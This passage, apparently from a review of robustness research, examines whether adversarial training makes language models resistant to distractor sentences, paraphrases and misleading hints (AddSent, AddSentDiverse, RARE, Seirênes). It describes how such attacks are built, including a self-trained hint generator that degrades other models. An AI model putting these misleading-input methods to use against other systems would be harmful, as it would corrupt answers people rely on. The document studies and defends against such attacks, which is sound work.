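If the model reads long passages, distractor sentences made from templates are a good place to start. They need no model access, and AdvRACE suggests that almost all of them can be valid. For short claims with regular phrasing, a few dozen hand-written rules will yield more valid failures for the effort, especially if they include negations. The 61 FEVER rules produced 21,348 new claims from 9,999 originals, so the work grows with the number of rules, not the number of examples.

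Paraphrases are worth the extra checking when the tester wants to know whether ordinary differences in wording affect the answers, which the other two strategies don't measure. The checking takes longer because fewer of the failures are valid. By the limits above, at least 83% of the failures caused by the hand-written FEVER rules were valid, compared with at most 52% of those caused by the synonym attack.

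Whichever strategy they use, testers should also run the unmodified inputs, with the same number of tries, and spend their checking time on the failures. Thorne and colleagues checked random claims, so their figures give only a range. Checking 100 random failures takes no longer than checking 100 random claims, and it gives a direct estimate of how many failures are valid.

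## Does training on adversarial examples make a model robust?

Researchers can take a few thousand inputs that fool a model, add them to its training data with the correct answers, and retrain it. The model nearly always does better on that kind of input afterwards. It may have become better at interpreting the text, or it may have learned to recognise the attack. Repeating the same attack can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing with a changed attack often can.

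### A model that learned where the distractor was

Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, one of the reading systems that AddSent had fooled. Having crowdworkers correct a distractor for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected sentences that AddSent's program generated. They trained one copy of BiDAF on the original SQuAD data and another on the same data plus passages with these sentences added.

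The model retrained with distractors scored 70.4 F1 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for the model trained without them, and did almost as well on ordinary questions (75.1 against 75.8). Jia and Liang then moved the distractor from the end of the passage to the front and changed the set of fake answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage" as the fake person. On this version the retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than the 34.3 of the model trained without distractors.

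Jia and Liang suggest that BiDAF had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. But it can't have ignored the last sentence every time, because it lost only 0.7 points on ordinary questions. If a passage has five sentences and the answer is equally likely to be in any of them, a model that never used the last one would lose about a fifth of its score, or 15 points. BiDAF probably learned something narrower, such as ignoring a last sentence that looks like one generated by AddSent.

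### More varied distractors

Wang and Bansal responded by varying the training examples. Their method, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor in a random place and takes the fake answer from SQuAD answers of the same type, so any city can replace any other. Altered passages made up 20% of the training data. The table gives F1 scores for a later, stronger version of BiDAF.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Distractor at end | At front | In a random place | At front, new fake answers |
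|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The middle row separates the effects of Jia and Liang's two changes. The AddSent-trained model's score fell almost 28 points when the distractor moved to the front and another five with the new fake answers, so the model had relied mostly on position. A model trained with distractors only at the front had the reverse problem, scoring 79.81 with them at the front and 60.22 with them at the end.

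AddSentDiverse did well on all four kinds of distractor, but its training data included every position in the test. Another model faced a harder test because it trained with distractors only in the middle of the passage. It scored 74.74 with the distractor at the end and 74.33 with it at the front.

Wang and Bansal also added input features marking which words in the question had a synonym or antonym in the passage, and vice versa. Without adversarial training, these features raised the AddSent score by only about two points. With AddSentDiverse training, they raised it to 78.91 and brought F1 on ordinary SQuAD back up to 84.49. Confusing "domestic" with "foreign" seldom causes a wrong answer on ordinary SQuAD passages, so the model had little need for the features until its training included distractors. Of the roughly 138 errors left on AddSent, 88 were on questions that the model also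 got wrong with no distractor.

All these tests still use AddSent's procedure for writing the distractor sentence. Wang and Bansal didn't try AddAny's gibberish or sentences that people wrote freely, so the model may have learned to resist only one kind of distractor.

*Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) tests a case where training and attack differ much more. The training adds small disturbances to the vectors that represent words inside the model, like the tiny pixel shifts in the image attacks, and uses no distractor sentences. It raised the F1 of RoBERTa-base, a pretrained model, by about 5% on AddSent and AddOneSent, and using separate disturbances for the passage and the question added about 1% more. These gains are far smaller than BiDAF's 35 points, but they can't come from recognising AddSent's sentences.

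### Retraining on paraphrases

Ribeiro and colleagues retrained both models on the original training data plus copies reworded with the replacement rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted. There were four such rules for the picture questions and 16 for the film reviews. To check whether this had fixed the faults, they applied the same rules to validation examples that the models had answered correctly.

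| Model | Error on ordinary examples | Error on reworded examples |
|---|---|---|
| Picture questions | 44.4% → 45.7% | 12.6% → 1.4% |
| Film reviews | 22.1% → 21.3% | 12.6% → 3.4% |

The changes in the first column are no bigger than those from retraining with a different random seed, so the repair did no measurable harm. This is the right test for a developer whose model has a known fault, because people do write "colour" and begin questions with "Which".

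Ribeiro and colleagues used the same rules for training and testing, so their result doesn't show that the model became less sensitive to wording in general. A model that has learned to treat "colour" like "color" may still wrongly answer "What shade is the tray?" Leaving one rule out of the training data and testing the model on it would have helped to show whether the improvement extends to other changes in wording.

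Iyyer and colleagues retrained their models on whole-sentence paraphrases from SCPN. SCPN's paraphrases then caused errors on fewer held-out examples, and accuracy on the ordinary test sets didn't fall. This is a somewhat harder test than four fixed replacements, because SCPN rewrites each new sentence differently. But SCPN generated the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the models could have adapted to patterns particular to its paraphrases.

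Training on paraphrases can also teach a model wrong answers if a rewording changes the correct answer but the example keeps its original label. Crowdworkers rejected the original label for almost a quarter of SCPN's successful attacks, so some of the training paraphrases probably had wrong labels too.

### Penalising broken rules

Minervini and Riedel could train on rule violations without labelling them, because their inconsistency loss depends only on the model's own probabilities. They added it to the ordinary training loss:

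$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{data}} + \lambda \max_{S} \mathcal{J}(S).$$

The first term measures the model's errors on labelled pairs, and the second measures how badly it breaks a logical rule on the worst set of sentences $S$ that the search can find. $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts, and the experiments used values from 0.0001 to 0.1. Training alternates between searching for sentences that break the rules under the model's current weights and updating those weights to reduce the combined loss. Because the search runs again for every batch, the model can't just memorise a fixed list of violations.

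If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that a contradicts b but only 0.2 that b contradicts a, training can reduce the penalty by raising the 0.2 or lowering the 0.9. The rule doesn't determine which change is right, so only the labelled data can move the model towards the correct answer.

Minervini and Riedel took three trained models and trained them for ten more passes through the data with the new loss. The table shows accuracy before and after this extra training. The last two columns use their sets of the 100 most inconsistent pairs.

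| Model | SNLI test | Pairs selected against the model itself | Pairs selected against another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99% → 81.12% | 51.5% → 92.5% | 47.9% → 74.0% (ESIM's pairs) |
| DAM | 86.29% → 86.43% | 47.4% → 83.3% | 55.7% → 71.4% (ESIM's pairs) |
| ESIM | 87.25% → 87.55% | 52.1% → 78.1% | 72.4% → 89.1% (DAM's pairs) |

The third column exaggerates the gains. Minervini and Riedel chose its pairs because the original model was inconsistent on them, so almost any change to the model's weights would probably have improved the score. The last column avoids this problem and still shows gains of between 16 and 26 points. These are gains in accuracy, not only in consistency, so the models' predictions didn't just become more consistent while remaining wrong.

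SNLI accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the test set has each pair in only one order and so rarely tests what models learn from the penalty. Minervini and Riedel suggest that models close to human accuracy on SNLI may get part of that accuracy from quirks in the data, which the rules don't help with. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, cBiLSTM gained 2.7 points and the other two models gained less than one.

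Every test used rules that the models had trained on. A useful further test would use a rule left out of training, for instance that if a entails b, and b contradicts c, then a contradicts c. A model that had learned what contradiction means should improve on that rule too.

### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues built a training set called NoisyInstruct to help current models cope with the distractors in NoisyBench. Some examples contain only a question. Others add a distractor, a hint, or both. The hint gives background that helps with the question but doesn't state the answer. They compared four methods:

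- Prompting gives the model instructions for finding relevant material in a long input and leaves its weights alone.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given answer together with the reference information behind it.
- Reinforcement learning on outcomes lets the model write its own attempts and rewards those with a correct final answer.
- The rationale-aware reward, RARE, adds a second reward to the one for outcomes. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model compares that with the reference.

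Lee and colleagues added the second reward because the outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A model may answer correctly from what it learned in training, without using the right text, and it may answer incorrectly because it never learned the necessary facts, not because other text distracted it.

The next table gives ordinary averages of the 11 NoisyBench scores with hard negatives, the distractors written to look relevant. (The untrained Qwen scores don't match those in NoisyBench's main comparison, so these may be different versions of the models.)

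| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Prompting | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Outcomes plus RARE | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites a model's earlier abilities. Outcome-based reinforcement learning helped the two smaller models substantially but barely helped the largest. RARE then added two or three points to each model's score. Most of the smaller models' improvement therefore came from outcome-based reinforcement learning, although Lee and colleagues present RARE as the main advance.

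Their percentage gains look much larger because they use the harmonic mean. They report a 306% gain for the DeepSeek model with hard negatives, largely because one customer-service score rose from 0.8 to 7.2, while the model's ordinary average rose by 58%. They also report a 55.4% gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6, not the printed 55.5, which makes the gain 25%.

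Resistance to distractors probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. Training with RARE also raised scores on the clean tests, and NoisyInstruct contains maths, science and code, so the models may have become better at the tasks themselves. The training sometimes helped little where distractors did the most damage. On questions that need several documents, Qwen3-4B scored 73.8 with a random document but 29.0 with hard negatives, and RARE raised the hard-negative score only to 32.0.

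This is only a partial test of a changed attack. The random documents and chats in NoisyBench come from different collections than those in NoisyInstruct, and Lee and colleagues found little similarity between the two sets. But they generated the hard negatives for both by the same procedure, except for those that came with the existing document tests.

### Letting the model write its own distractions

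A fixed training set has another weakness, which is that the model eventually learns to get past it. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, have one model both write distractions and learn to resist them, so the attack changes as the model improves. Each maths problem goes through three rounds:

1. The model answers the problem eight times without any distraction.
2. It writes two misleading hints, each a plausible argument that leads towards a wrong answer.
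3. It answers the problem eight more times with each hint.

When it answers, the model earns a reward for being right, with or without a hint. When it writes a hint $h$ for problem $q$, its reward is the drop in its own success rate $\hat p$:

$$\hat p(q) - \hat p(q,h).$$

If the model solves a problem seven times out of eight on its own and three times out of eight with the hint, the reward for the hint is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. If the model solves the problem only one time out of eight without a hint, the reward can't exceed 0.125. The largest rewards therefore go to hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve.

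When a model answers incorrectly after a hint, the hint isn't always the cause. One problem asks how many numbers below 1,000 keep their value when read in the smallest base that allows their digits. (72 contains a 7, so it is read in base 8, where it equals 58.) The model's hint was that only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 would work. In one attempt, the model rejected the hint and reached the right answer, 279. In another, it also rejected the hint but answered 271, because it counted the numbers that contain a 9 and forgot 1 to 8.

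Training this way also improved performance on ordinary maths problems. Across seven competition-level tests without hints, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 47.8 to 58.0, while two standard reinforcement-learning methods with the same training budget raised it to 52.1 and 53.7. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B also improved more with this method than with standard training.

Zhang and colleagues tested only the 4B model on the changed attacks. Two of the five tests alter the competition problems themselves. In the other three, Gemini 3 Flash wrote distracting text using prompts unrelated to the training, and two of those three tests cover subjects other than maths.

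| Test | Before | After Seirênes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on competition problems with simple changes | 93.9 | 97.4 |
| Accuracy on competition problems with hard changes | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| Loss from distractors, school maths (GSMIR) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| Loss from distractors, exam questions (MMLU) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| Loss from distractors, elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 19.03 | 16.21 |

The performance loss from distractors nearly halved on the exam questions and fell somewhat on the science questions. It didn't fall on school maths, even though that test is closest in subject to the training data. The loss there was already small, so there was less room for improvement.

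The comparison also lacks a model given the same amount of ordinary maths training, so nobody can tell how much of Seirênes's improvement comes from the misleading hints and how much from better reasoning in general. Zhang and colleagues do compare Seirênes with three models trained with helpful hints, whose average losses were slightly larger than the untrained model's. They suggest that helpful hints may make a model more trusting, which is possible.

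There is better evidence that the hints have to keep changing. Zhang and colleagues trained two other copies of the model on hints written in advance, one with hints from the untrained model and the other with hints from Gemini 3 Flash. Both ended up less accurate than Seirênes. They also measured the share of training steps at which hints lowered the success rate by more than five points. Between the first and second halves of training, that share fell from 8.7% to 3.9% with the untrained model's hints and from 3.9% to 1.0% with Gemini's, but rose from 18.4% to 20.4% with hints that kept changing.

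Hints written by the trained 4B model also hurt stronger models, lowering GPT-5.1's average from 39.6 to 35.7 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4 to 73.2. The method that makes one model more robust therefore also produces an attacker that needs little compute and works against others, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether trained models ignore relevant details

A model that learns to ignore distractors could also learn to ignore useful information. Seirênes seems the most exposed to this risk, because every hint in its training is meant to mislead. A model could do well in that training by ignoring all hints. Zhang and colleagues don't report what happens when the trained model gets a correct hint.

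NoisyInstruct guards against the problem better because some of its examples contain both a helpful hint and a distractor, and RARE rewards the model for picking out the helpful part. NoisyBench includes two tests, MultihopRAG and Musique, in which the model has to combine information from several documents. If training had taught the models to distrust documents in general, both scores should have fallen. With a random document added, training with RARE lowered all three models' scores on MultihopRAG by one to three points but raised them on Musique by three to 12, so the models don't seem to have learned a general distrust of documents.

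Scores on ordinary data support the same conclusion. Adversarial training lowered the reading systems' scores by about a point at most, and the newer models' scores rose. But ordinary tests contain few details that look irrelevant but matter, so a fault limited to such details would barely change the average score.

Paired problems would directly test whether a model has learned to skip distractor sentences. For example, suppose Beth bakes 96 cookies, and an extra sentence adds that five of them were a little smaller than the rest. That sentence doesn't matter if the question is how many cookies each of 16 people gets, and the answer is six. But if the question is how many cookies were full size, the answer is 91, and a model that has learned to skip such sentences will output 96.
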